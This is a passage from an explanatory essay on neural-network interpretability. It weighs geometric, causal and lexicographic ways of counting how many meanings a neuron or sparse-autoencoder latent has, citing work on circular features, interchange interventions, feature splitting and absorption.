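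The comparison with "bank" is limited because "river" has a meaning of its own, whereas the neurons that disambiguate their neighbours may be just as ambiguous. They may be more like letters than words. The letter "a" doesn't have the meanings of "cat" and "car" just because it occurs in both words. On this view, an individual neuron in an early layer doesn't have several meanings, because only the combination of neurons has a meaning. That seems right for "social security", but it is less convincing for the cat-and-car neuron, whose activation alone narrows the content to a few kinds of picture.

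### Circles and surfaces

Under the geometric notion, one number, the distance along a line, is enough for each content. This seems wrong for days of the week. Sunday is as close to Monday as Monday is to Tuesday, so all seven days should be at equal distances from their neighbours, which is possible on a circle but not on a straight line.

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, looked for features that need more than one dimension. Any two directions define a plane, so they needed a way to tell a genuinely two-dimensional feature from two ordinary ones placed side by side. Let $\mathbf{f}$ be the list of numbers that describes the feature on an input. The feature is *reducible* if some rotation and shift of $\mathbf{f}$ divides it into two parts, $\mathbf{a}$ and $\mathbf{b}$, whose joint probability distribution has one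 of two forms:

$$p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = p(\mathbf{a})\,p(\mathbf{b}) \qquad \text{or} \qquad p(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b}) = w\,p_1(\mathbf{a})\,\delta(\mathbf{b}) + (1-w)\,p_2(\mathbf{a},\mathbf{b})$$

In the form on the left, the parts are statistically independent. Engels and colleagues suggest the latitude and longitude of places as an example. The form on the right mixes two kinds of case that never overlap. In a share $w$ of cases, $\mathbf{b}$ is exactly zero (expressed by $\delta(\mathbf{b})$) and only $\mathbf{a}$ varies. Their example is a code for dog breeds in which each breed has its own axis and no two axes are ever used together. A feature is irreducible if no combination of rotation and shift makes it fit either form.

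A continuous circle is irreducible. Its horizontal and vertical positions aren't independent, since a point at the far right can't also be at the top, and rotating the circle doesn't change this. No part of the circle lies along a straight line either.

Real data never fit such definitions exactly, so the researchers measured how close the parts were to being independent and what share of the points fell in a narrow band around a line. They grouped SAE latents with similar directions and applied these measures to 1,000 groups from GPT-2. The groups for days of the week, months, and years of the twentieth century each formed a circle and ranked 9th, 28th and 15th, respectively.

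To test whether models use the circles, the researchers asked Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B questions such as "What day is two days from Monday?" They located the circle in the models' internal state at the word "Monday", moved the point to the position of another day and replaced everything outside the circle with its average. In early layers, this shifted the models' answers towards those for the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's entire state did.

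If "day of the week" is one content, it needs a plane, so the geometric notion has to allow a unit to be a plane or a larger space. Several studies from 2026 also describe contents that need more than one direction. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, recovered a map of the night sky from the activations of large language models, with typical errors as low as 12 to 21 degrees. The map lies on a sphere, which needs three dimensions. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) reports that the direction from which a simple classifier can read an estimated average rotates as the average changes, so no single direction carries the estimate. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes a language model that keeps a count when deciding where to break lines of text. The count is one quantity, but the model stores it along a rippling curve in a space of several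 dimensions, which keeps different counts distinguishable.

It is harder to say whether each of these is one content or many. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether the stretches of the circle between days mean anything. They moved the state of Llama 3.1 8B around the circle at a steady speed in an early layer. The model's behaviour changed in seven steps, changing little near each day and rapidly between days.

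Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the state towards Sunday, as if the circle tracked time continuously. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving the state halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour for a train by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large move along a direction outside the circle changed it by one to two hours, so the model apparently stores the time of day separately.

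If this is right, the circle consists of seven separate states arranged in a ring. It would then be a mixture under the strict definition, because the days never occur together and each lies on its own line. It still does well on the softened measure, since no narrow band contains more than a small share of the points. The arrangement is compatible with counting the days either as one content with seven values or as seven contents.

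Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that days are an unusually favourable case for separate states, and they leave continuous quantities such as colour to later work. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) reports that models' outputs change smoothly along curves for colour and temperature. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* adds that a set of separate features and a continuous curve are sometimes equivalent descriptions.

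Prieto and colleagues raise a different doubt about circles. Their word-compressing network also arranged the months in a circle, although it never had to calculate with dates. The circle came from the text, in which January appears more often with February and December than with August. Prieto and colleagues distinguish features that mark the *presence* of something, such as the word "January", from features that store a *value*, such as a coordinate. Networks trained to add numbers on a clock face also have circles, but these come from two stored values, the sine and the cosine of an angle. Prieto and colleagues would count such a circle as two features, each with its own direction. Engels and colleagues would count it as a single irreducible feature, even if they agreed on every measurement, because their definition does not separate values that depend on each other, as the sine and cosine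 do.

### Regions instead of directions

Black and colleagues question whether a direction keeps the same meaning along its whole length. If a network only multiplied activations by fixed weights and added the results, doubling all the activations in a layer would double every label's score and leave the order of the labels unchanged. But with ReLU, doubling the activations can switch later neurons on or off. When Black and colleagues scaled up the activations for a photograph of a cougar, the network classified it as a cheetah.

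"Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens" proposes looking at regions of activation space instead of directions. Each ReLU neuron divides the space of possible inputs to its layer into a side where it is on and a side where it is off. Together, the neurons cut the space into many flat-sided regions called polytopes. Within a polytope, the same neurons are always on, so the whole network acts as one fixed weighted sum plus a constant. Neighbouring polytopes usually differ by a single neuron, and the network transforms the inputs in them almost identically. On this view, the unit with a single meaning is a group of neighbouring polytopes.

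The triangle is a simple example of this. The three later neurons that read snow, violins and maps divide the plane into six wedges. Only one reading is positive in three of the wedges, and two are positive in the other three.

To test the idea, Black and colleagues grouped similar activations from InceptionV1 and GPT-2, and most groups seemed to have one meaning, such as a type of animal or strings of DNA. Grouping inputs only by which neurons were on or off also worked. As predicted, polytope boundaries were slightly denser between images of different classes than between images of the same class. But when the researchers scaled activations up, the network's answer often changed in places with few boundaries, where the theory had led them to expect many.

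They also found that directions extracted from the same layers by a standard statistical method were largely monosemantic. At least in these networks, then, directions keep their meaning over a wide range of states, and it isn't clear that regions are a better choice.

Regions also have a serious drawback, which is that a real layer would need one for every combination of contents that ever occurs. A wedge where the snow and violin readings are both positive, for example, stands for the combination of snow and violins. Directions let us describe the same state as snow plus violins and understand each separately. Black and colleagues admit that they don't yet know how to recover this advantage with regions. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) tries to combine the approaches by dividing activation space into regions and finding a few directions of variation within each. This might suit the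 weekday circle, which seems to consist of seven regions in which small movements make little difference.

### Geometry counts vehicles

All these proposals are ways to count the structures that carry meaning, whether lines, planes or regions, but the question was how many meanings each structure has. Knowing that two directions are distinct doesn't tell us what either of them means, or whether either means only one thing.

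The definition assumes a list of contents, with one direction for each. Elhage and colleagues note that whether a representation is linear depends on what one takes the features to be. If the list included "cat or front of a car", the cat-and-car neuron's own axis could be the direction for it, and the neuron would be monosemantic. If the list included "sleek things" instead, that might be the neuron's single content. AISafety.info replies that a neuron for sleek things should also activate for snakes and ferrets, and that experiments on neurons like this one found only cats and cars. That reply relies on which inputs activate the neuron, so geometry has not replaced the earlier tests.

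*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* describes a clear case of polysemanticity, in which a neuron combines contents that vary independently and don't interact in the process that generates the data. Researchers can construct artificial data that meets these conditions, but cats, whiskers and sofas don't vary independently in photographs.

The number of directions can also be higher or lower than the number of contents. Latents with different directions may have nearly the same content, and SAEs of different sizes find different sets of directions in the same layer. Conversely, *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) warns that measures of superposition can confuse a shared word with shared storage. For example, a neuron that responds only to the written word "bank" may seem to hold two unrelated contents.

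The arrangement of feature directions can change while the features' meanings stay the same. When Prieto and colleagues gave their network more dimensions, the twelve month directions stopped forming a circle and became nearly perpendicular, but "January" presumably kept its meaning.

Geometry can still rule out some answers. If a network is in the same state whether A or B is present, as in the one-neuron model of Bricken and colleagues, no part of that state can mean A rather than B. Separate contents therefore require distinguishable states, but these aren't sufficient, because later layers may ignore the difference.

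The shape of a representation, even one as striking as a circle, may not reveal what a network does with it. Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) found that, to work out which month is six months after August, the model adds six and eight to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than moving halfway round the circle. It does the addition with the same 28 neurons that it uses for ordinary sums. When the researchers copied part of the model's state from the sum "6 + 8" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February".

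## One meaning as one causal role

Under the causal notion of meaning, a unit has one meaning if it acts as one variable in the network's computation. A variable is a quantity that a procedure computes at one step and uses at a later one, such as a running total. This notion relies on experiments that test what part of a model's state does, regardless of its shape or which inputs produce it. In one such experiment, researchers copied the result of "6 + 8" into a question about months.

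### Copying a sum from one run into another

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, which we can call $a$, $b$ and $c$. A person might add $a$ and $b$, remember the result and then add $c$. Suppose the network does the same, and a group of neurons at location $L$ holds the intermediate sum $a + b$. An experimenter can test this with an interchange intervention:

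1. Run the network on 4, 5 and 6, and record the state at $L$. If the hypothesis is right, this state stands for 9.
2. Run the network on 1, 2 and 3, but replace the state at $L$ with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6.

An output of 12 would show that the state at $L$ matters, but it would not show that $L$ holds $a + b$. With these particular numbers, the output would also be 12 if $L$ held $a + c$ or $b + c$. Copying the state from a run on 8, 1 and 5 separates the hypotheses:

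| What the state at $L$ holds | Output with the state from 4, 5, 6 | Output with the state from 8, 1, 5 |
|---|---|---|
| $a + b$ | 9 + 3 = 12 | 9 + 3 = 12 |
| $a + c$ | 10 + 2 = 12 | 13 + 2 = 15 |
| $b + c$ | 11 + 1 = 12 | 6 + 1 = 7 |
| $a + b + c$ | 15 | 14 |
| Nothing that later layers use | 6 | 6 |

Geiger and colleagues therefore require the prediction to hold for every pair of inputs:

$$N_{L \leftarrow (a',b',c')}(a,b,c) = (a' + b') + c$$

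The left side is the network's output on $a$, $b$ and $c$ when the state at $L$ comes from a run on $a'$, $b'$ and $c'$. If every variable in the procedure passes such a test, the procedure is a causal abstraction of the network, which is a simpler description in which changing a variable has the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons.

Real networks seldom match a procedure perfectly, so researchers report interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) uses it to measure how closely a procedure fits the network. The paper also extends the method to variables spread over many neurons. The experimenter translates the layer's state into new coordinates, makes the swap there and translates the result back. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) applies this to a version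 of GPT-2 small that had learned to add three numbers. It compares five hypotheses about each layer: that the layer still holds three separate numbers, that it holds one of three possible partial sums, or that it already holds the total.

The two columns of the table agree for $a + b$ because 4 + 5 and 8 + 1 are both 9. If later layers treat the two states alike, the state for 9 is general in the linguists' sense: it has one content that covers several cases. The inputs "4, 5" and "8, 1" don't look alike, so a score based on input similarity could easily rate such a unit as incoherent.

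The method also distinguishes what a unit contributes from what merely correlates with it. If large values of $c$ usually came with large values of $a$, one could partly predict $c$ from the state at $L$. But changing only $c$ in the run that supplies the state would not change the output after the swap. As Geiger and colleagues put it, information about $c$ is then not causally represented at $L$, so the correlation doesn't give the unit a second meaning.

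They tried the method on two networks trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using sentences full of words such as "every", "no" and "not every". A version of BERT got 88 per cent right, and interchange interventions showed that it partly followed a procedure from logic that compares the sentences phrase by phrase. An older type of network got 46 per cent right and showed no sign of the procedure. Many researchers call interchange interventions activation patching. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) relates the technique to 2020 work in which Vig and colleagues traced gender bias through the layers of a language model.

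### Variables with no counterpart in the input

Some variables would be almost impossible to identify from the inputs that activate them. Suppose a network has to repeat one step several times and keeps count. The count reaches 3 on every input that needs at least three repetitions, whatever the input is about, so a researcher who looked at those inputs would see no pattern. An interchange intervention could reveal the counter. If the researcher copied the state for a count of 3 into a run that had done only one repetition, the network should stop two repetitions early.

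It isn't clear whether language models keep such counters while they work out a single word, but they do compute intermediate quantities. For example, when Llama 3.1 8B works out that six months after August is February, it first computes 14, a number that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Subject-verb agreement is a second case. An English verb has to agree with its subject even when a relative clause comes between them, as in "The keys that the man lost are here". In small language models from the Pythia family, some SAE latents seem to signal to later layers whether the subject is singular or plural. But the texts that activate these latents most across a large dataset suggest a more specific meaning, so a description based on those texts would be too narrow to cover the latents' role in agreement.

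The latents may also do something else in sentences without relative clauses. An interchange intervention tests a unit on one task, and a unit with a single role in that task can have several roles across all text. A claim that a unit has one causal role should therefore include the range of inputs to which it applies.

### A swap test for units

Interchange interventions could provide a network counterpart of the linguists' conjunction test, which makes one word serve two descriptions at once. The test described here is a new proposal, not an established method. For a unit that activates on two kinds of input, such as cats and cars, a researcher would record its activation on one kind, insert it into a run on the other, and check whether later layers process it the same way.

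In this simple form, the test doesn't work for single neurons. A neuron's activation is only a number, so if it is 1 on both pictures, the swap can't change anything. Take an invented layer with three neurons. Neuron $u$ responds to cats and cars, $k$ only to cats and $r$ only to cars. The next layer computes

$$\text{cat score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + k - 1), \qquad \text{car score} = \mathrm{ReLU}(u + r - 1)$$

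The swap is more informative if the new activation comes from a neutral picture, such as an empty beach, on which $u$ is 0:

| Picture | Source of $u$'s activation | Cat score | Car score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | The same picture | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | A car picture | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | A beach picture | 0 | 0 |
| Car | The same picture | 0 | 1 |
| Car | A cat picture | 0 | 1 |
| Car | A beach picture | 0 | 0 |

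Swapping the unit's activation between the cat picture and the car picture changes nothing, but removing it lowers the cat score in one and the car score in the other, so by this test the unit has two roles. By contrast, we would expect removing the activation of InceptionV1's dog-head neuron to lower the scores for dog breeds whichever way the dog was facing.

The swap between cat and car has no effect, much as "The book on the shelf is a bestseller" sounds normal whether or not "book" has two senses. "Shelf" and "bestseller" may each select a sense of "book", and neurons $k$ and $r$ similarly determine what the next layer does with $u$. A direct swap is more useful for units that take more than one number to describe, such as the plane that contains the days of the week, because two active states of such a unit can differ.

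The test needs a control, because a unit's effect also depends on how close later neurons are to their thresholds, so removing $u$ might affect two cat pictures quite differently. The difference between cats and cars counts only if it is clearly larger than the usual difference among cats or among cars. The test would also be hard to apply to overlapping contents, as linguists' tests are with "dog". If a unit stood for both "dog" and "greyhound", removing it while the network processed a picture of a greyhound would remove both contents at once.

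A more serious objection is that $u$ does the same thing in every run, which is to add its activation to both sums. One could describe this as the single role of supporting "cat" or "car", whichever has other evidence. The unit has one role if we measure its effect before the ReLU, but two if we measure it at the scores. Joining two things with "or" can therefore make them look like one in a description of a unit's effects, just as it can in a description of its inputs. The fairest place to measure is probably where the network uses information about cats and cars for different purposes, but finding that point requires some knowledge of what the network does.

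The nearest precedent is an experiment in Brian Huang's *Measuring Monosemanticity via Causal Scrubbing*. It used the ten neurons in GPT-2 small whose activations best matched a list of prepositions. For each neuron, Huang replaced its activations with ones from other texts, swapping prepositions only with prepositions and other words only with other words. If a neuron only distinguishes prepositions from other words, these swaps should hardly affect the model's predictions. For all ten neurons, they changed the model's predicted probabilities less than unrestricted random swaps did. The results were inconsistent when Huang instead measured how well the model predicted the actual next word.

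Because these swaps stay within one kind of word, they test whether a neuron makes any finer distinctions. They would not detect the invented neuron $u$ if the list of concepts contained "cat or car", because every swap within that category would leave the output unchanged.

### What activates a unit and what it does

Two sets of experiments from 2025 measured how well the input side of an SAE latent matches its output side. In *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) listed the 20 tokens that each latent's direction most directly favours as the next word. A latent's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that also appear on this list. For the output score, they raised the latent's activation while the model read the neutral phrase "In my experience," and measured how likely the top token on the list became.

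They scored 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, 6,800 in all. In the first half of the layers, latents tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. In the layers between, both scores tended to be low. Very few latents scored high on both.

One latent in layer 8 activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is close to zero. Raising its activation moderately had no recognisable effect, and raising it a lot made the model write "school" over and over, as if the last word had been "primary". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Raising its activation by the right amount made the model write about a girl whose hair was a mess.

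Scores like these matter for steering, which means raising or lowering a unit's activation to push a model's text towards some topic. On a benchmark called AxBench, other researchers had reported a score of 0.191 for latents from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Arad and colleagues reached 0.546 by discarding latents with output scores below 0.1, which they describe as a nearly threefold improvement. But they got 0.293 without discarding any, so the selection itself raised the score by a factor of about 1.9. In layer 31 it raised the score only from 0.387 to 0.470. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) reaches the compatible conclusion, using several steering methods and tasks, that the latents whose activations correlate best with a behaviour aren't the best ones for producing it.

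*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan et al., 2025) compared two ways of describing a unit. A language model wrote one description from texts that activate the unit and another from the words that the unit makes more likely. To test a description against the unit's effects, the researchers steered a model with that unit and two random ones, then asked a judge model which of the three resulting sets of texts matched the description. Descriptions from inputs were generally better than those from outputs at predicting what activates a unit and worse at predicting its effects, with gaps that reached 15 to 30 percentage points. Descriptions that combined both kinds of evidence did best overall.

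The researchers then compared the two descriptions of 100 latents by hand, using only descriptions that had passed both tests:

| Relation between the two descriptions | Share of latents |
|---|---|
| Similar | 41% |
| Different aspects that fit together | 23% |
| The output description is a broader version of the input description | 23% |
| No clear relation | 13% |

One latent activates on text about business competition and makes words about war more likely. These two sides fit together, and we need both to identify the latent's content, which is something like "war" in a business or social setting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war".

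The inputs that activate a feature are often related closely enough to its effects that one can help to find the other. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 latents that seemed never to activate and wrote prompts based on the words that each latent makes the model more likely to output. These prompts activated 62 per cent of the latents in the residual stream, the running state that each layer of a language model reads and adds to. They activated only 9 per cent of the latents in the MLP layers, the blocks of neurons that read from this stream and write back to it. Each latent had up to 1,600 chances to activate, so some may have done so by luck.

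A latent isn't polysemantic just because its two sides differ. A language model predicts the next word, so a unit that detects "primary" should favour "school", and a unit that favours "hair" may well activate on words that often come before "hair". Each unit has one causal role, which is to link a condition to a result. If we counted the condition and the result as separate meanings, almost every useful unit would have two, because a unit that only repeated its input would contribute nothing new. On the causal notion, a unit has several meanings only if it has unrelated roles. The 13 per cent of latents with no clear relation between their sides are candidates, but even they may each have a single role that the descriptions miss.

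### Which criteria define monosemanticity

*Getting Monosemantic About Monosemanticity*, a paper from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, lists five criteria that researchers use to decide whether a unit is monosemantic:

- It activates on a coherent set of inputs.
- It reliably detects a particular concept.
- A short description in ordinary language fits its behaviour.
- It plays a single causal role in the model's computation.
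- Nobody can split it into smaller components.

One unit can meet some of these criteria and fail others. The paper argues that much of the resulting disagreement is only apparent, because the criteria serve three different purposes. Some provide inconclusive evidence that a unit is monosemantic. Others describe properties that make a unit easier for people to understand. Only two define monosemanticity. The unit must correspond to a single causally relevant variable in the model's computation, and splitting it further must not improve the explanation at the chosen level of detail.

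Coherent inputs are evidence that a feature has one meaning, but a feature can have either without the other, just as a fever is evidence of an infection but can occur without one, and an infection can occur without a fever. The top examples for random directions in BERT were coherent, and a counter could be a single variable without having coherent inputs. Zhang and Wang deny both that a good description score proves that a unit has one meaning and that having one meaning guarantees a good score.

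The two defining criteria also help when someone coins a single word for cats and the fronts of cars. On the causal view, the word matters only if the network itself uses "cat or front of a car" as one quantity. If later layers use the neuron's activity in one way for cats and in another for cars, the neuron has two meanings. "Base64" can name a single meaning if later layers treat all base64 text alike for some purpose.

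By the same reasoning, the neuron in the one-neuron language model corresponds to exactly one variable, because the downstream computation cannot distinguish A from B. This result is less comfortable, as many researchers would call the neuron polysemantic, given that A and B are unrelated. The causal notion counts only the one distinction that the network uses.

The proposal doesn't specify how detailed an explanation should be, which matters because a more detailed one may need more variables. It also doesn't specify what a variable represents. We can know that later layers use a unit as one quantity without knowing whether that quantity represents dogs or dog-like shapes, although some philosophers hold that how other parts of a system use a state helps determine what it represents. The proposal also depends on researchers being able to identify the variables in a network's computation,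 and two results cast doubt on that.

### Directions that only seem to carry a variable

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that an interchange intervention can succeed on a direction that the network doesn't normally use. Their simplest example is a network that takes in a number $x$ and returns it unchanged. In between are three neurons:

$$h_1 = x, \qquad h_2 = 0, \qquad h_3 = x, \qquad \text{output} = 0 \times h_1 + 2 \times h_2 + 1 \times h_3$$

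The number reaches the output through $h_3$. Nothing reads $h_1$, and $h_2$ would affect the output but is always zero.

Now consider the diagonal direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. For an input of 3, the neurons' state is (3, 0, 3), and for an input of 5, it is (5, 0, 5). Along the diagonal, the two states differ by $2/\sqrt{2}$. To copy the value for 5 into the run on 3, the experimenter moves the state by that amount along the diagonal:

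$$(3, 0, 3) + \frac{2}{\sqrt{2}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}}, 0\right) = (4, 1, 3)$$

The output is then 2 × 1 + 3 = 5, as if the diagonal direction had held the input. But the two states differ along the diagonal only because of $h_1$, which has no effect on the output. The output changes only because the swap makes $h_2$ nonzero, and $h_2$ is otherwise always zero. If the experimenter swapped both $h_1$ and $h_2$ in full, the state would become (5, 0, 3) and the output would still be 3.

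Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences in which, for example, Mary and John go shopping and John then hands something to someone. The right next word is "Mary", the name that has occurred only once. Part of the model's method is to track whether the repeated name came first or second. The researchers used an automatic search for a direction that would make the model prefer the wrong name when they copied its value from a sentence with the names in the other order. They searched both in the residual stream and in an MLP layer that, according to earlier work, contributed little to this task. The results show how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. At 100 per cent, the preference disappears on average:

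| What the researchers swapped | MLP layer | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The whole state | −8% | 124% |
| The direction that the search found | 47% | 141% |
| That direction without the part that has no direct effect | 14% | 128% |

Swapping one direction in the MLP layer had a far larger effect than swapping the whole layer, which is a warning sign. Most of that effect vanished when the researchers removed the part of the direction that doesn't influence the layer's output. The effect of swapping a direction in the residual stream remained after the same check, and the researchers conclude that this direction does represent the order of the names.

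A successful swap on a carefully chosen direction is therefore not enough to show that a unit plays the part of a variable. The researcher also has to check that the unit has an effect during ordinary runs. Makelov and colleagues note that in the three-neuron network it is partly arbitrary which direction counts as the real one, because in rotated coordinates the diagonal plays the role of $h_3$. They argue that this doesn't apply to GPT-2, where the rotation would have to mix neurons from separate components. Other researchers have disputed some criticisms of causal methods, including theirs.

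### Mappings that fit any procedure

To find variables spread over many neurons, researchers translate the network's activations into new coordinates. The second result, from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025), is a proof that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild assumptions any procedure that solves a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves it.

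The adding network shows roughly why. Suppose one layer has a different state for every input, so that its state identifies all three numbers. An unrestricted translation can then work like an enormous lookup table, labeling the states so that one coordinate holds $a + b$, or equally $b + c$. After a swap, it can translate the new combination of labels back into a state from which the later layers give the required answer. The proof assumes that such a state exists for every possible answer and that no layer loses information about the input. It also assumes that the possible inputs can be put in a numbered list, as texts can, and that the network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the procedure's steps.

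Sutter and colleagues found that flexible translations also succeed in practice, even on networks that can't do the task. They tested language models from the Pythia family on completing sentences with one of two names. Only the larger models, with 160 million and 410 million parameters, had learned the task. With a flexible translation, interchange intervention accuracy reached 100 per cent on untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. The translation was evidently performing computation that the researchers would have attributed to the model.

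One response is to allow only linear translations, which amount to rotating the layer's coordinates. Under this restriction, the procedure fit almost perfectly only in the fully trained model, so the test again distinguished a network that had learned the task from one that hadn't. But the restriction assumes that networks store variables along straight directions, which makes the causal notion depend on the same hypothesis as the geometric one. A linear test may miss any variables that lie along curves.

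Another response is to consider how complex the translation is. As the 410-million-parameter model learned the task, simpler and simpler translations fit perfectly, which suggests that training had made the variable easier to use. But Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how much complexity to allow, and they point out that researchers who train classifiers to read contents from activations never settled the same question.

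The problem is less severe for someone who asks about a particular unit, because the theorem applies to researchers who search for a translation that makes a procedure fit. Unit 55 of InceptionV1 is a single neuron, so researchers can test what it does in pictures of cats and cars by changing its activation, without choosing a translation. The same is true of an SAE latent if its direction comes from training that never used the model's output. This is a good reason to choose the unit before testing its causal role.

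Sutter and colleagues cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that several procedures can fit the same network, so a unit might correspond to one variable in one procedure and to a mixture of two in another. Swaps for which the procedures predict different results could rule some of them out, as the run on 8, 1 and 5 did for the adding network. If every available swap fits both procedures, the causal notion doesn't give a single count of the unit's meanings.

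## How finely to divide meanings

All four notions require counting meanings, and any count depends on the grain, or how finely one divides contents. A unit that responds to dogs has one content if the alternatives are cats and horses, but hundreds if every breed is a separate content. Sense generality explains how one meaning can cover several kinds of case, but not which kinds to start from. Dictionary writers face this problem with every entry, and some have concluded that the usual way of counting word meanings is mistaken.

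### Groups of uses, components or one abstract meaning

Kilgarriff (1997), in *I don't believe in word senses*, starts from how lexicographers work. They find every line containing a word in a large collection of text, group the lines that have much in common, work out what unites each group and write a definition for it. On this account, a word's uses are basic, and a sense is only a group of them. A group gets its own definition if it is frequent enough and readers could not easily predict it from the word's other uses. Lexicographers set both thresholds to suit the dictionary's readers and page limit.

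In the British National Corpus, "handbag" and its related forms occur 715 times, and about 97 per cent of these refer to the ordinary bag. The rest include references to handbags as weapons, especially Margaret Thatcher's, and to a kind of dance music from around 1990. A general dictionary leaves out the music, but a dictionary of 1990s music journalism would include it. Dictionaries also disagree about more common words. One gives "knife" separate senses for the weapon and the piece of cutlery, while another has a single sense for anything with a blade.

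Kilgarriff concludes that a set of word senses that serves no particular task is "not a coherent concept". Some words still have the same number of senses for nearly every task. "Pike" has two, because almost anyone who needs to understand a sentence about a pike needs to know whether it is a fish or a weapon.

Hanks (2000), in *Do Word Meanings Exist?*, objects to numbered lists of senses for a different reason. In 1,000 uses of the noun "bank", Hanks found none in which the financial and riverside meanings were equally plausible, but many uses, such as "blood bank", fit neither meaning fully. Hanks therefore thinks that a word has a potential for meaning, made up of several components, and that context activates some of them. The components of the financial "bank" include an institution, a building, storage, safekeeping and money, and "blood bank" involves only some of these. "Climb" combines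 clambering with upward movement, but someone who climbs into the back seat of a car only clambers.

Components that look like rival senses can also be active together. For example, a committee with little "checking power" can do little to inspect things or to stop them. On this view, we should count components instead of senses, and a few components can account for many uses. Even so, Hanks thinks there is no single correct answer to how fine the distinctions should be, such as whether a sand bank and a shingle bank are the same kind of thing.

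The linguist Charles Ruhl argues that most words have only one meaning. Almost every word that supposedly has several meanings needs context to show which one applies, so Ruhl infers that the variation comes from the context and that the word itself has one abstract meaning, which the context fills in. The linguist Wallis Reid adds that once we allow for what the context contributes, a list of senses is no more informative than the abstract meaning. On this view, only homonyms such as "bank" have more than one meaning.

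"Sanction" seems to support Ruhl. It can mean a punishment or an endorsement, but Kilgarriff cites sentences about social control, collected by Göran Kjellmer, in which it means neither in particular. Kjellmer suggests that readers understand the word as something like "control" until the context calls for more. Kilgarriff's "handbag" example counts against Ruhl. A football manager described a scuffle between players as "handbags at ten paces". "Briefcases at ten paces" would not mean the same thing, although a briefcase would work equally well as a weapon. The context is identical, so "handbag" must contribute something beyond an abstract meaning such as "small bag".

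Each view suggests a way to count the meanings of a unit in a network. We could sort the unit's inputs into as many groups as a given purpose requires, break its direction into components, or assign it one general meaning and use the rest of the layer to determine the details.

### Feature splitting

The size of an SAE affects how finely its latents divide meanings. When researchers train a larger SAE on the same layer, several narrower latents often replace one broad latent. They call this feature splitting. For example, Bricken and colleagues found a latent for base64 that split into three in a larger SAE: one for letters, one for digits and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text. Zhang and colleagues define an ideal split as one in which the narrower latents together cover the same inputs as the broad one and hardly overlap.

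When a larger SAE splits a latent, it can separate unrelated meanings or divide a general one. Barez and colleagues give the example of a latent that responds to "bank" in both financial and geographical texts and splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But a latent for punctuation marks may split into latents for commas, full stops and question marks, each covering only part of the general meaning. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the larger SAE may then have no latent for punctuation in general, even if the language model uses that category. In that case, the finer division would describe the model less well.

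Whether the broad feature survives a split depends on what one compares. Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026), in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, analyse an ideal split in which all the latents have the same direction. The broad latent has activation $z$. Each narrower latent also has activation $z$ on its own share of the inputs and is zero elsewhere. Let $m$ be the average of $z^2$ over all inputs, and let $m_i$ be the part of that average that comes from the share of latent $i$. The cosine similarity between the activations of the broad latent and those of latent $i$ is then

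$$\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{m \, m_i}} = \sqrt{\frac{m_i}{m}}$$

If a latent splits into four equal parts, its activation similarity to each is √¼, or 0.5. Someone who compares activations would find no close match for the broad latent in the larger SAE, while someone who compares directions would find four perfect matches. Suvorikova and colleagues prove that either measure can be 1 while the other is 0.

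### Absorption

A broad latent can also remain in a larger SAE but stop responding to some of the inputs it should cover. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this absorption in *A is for Absorption*. They looked for latents in Gemma 2 2B that indicate the first letter of a word, and found one that seemed to stand for "starts with S". F1 combines precision (which Bricken and colleagues call specificity) with sensitivity, and a perfect detector scores 1. This latent scored 0.81, but it was inactive on "short", a word that the model can spell.

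A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its direction includes a "starts with S" component about a fifth as large as the main latent's, but its activation was about five times as strong, so it contributed about as much "starts with S" to the model's state. On this word, setting the "short" latent to zero affected the model's preference for the letter S far more than doing the same to any other latent. After the researchers removed the "starts with S" component from the "short" latent's direction, setting that latent to zero no longer had a significant effect.

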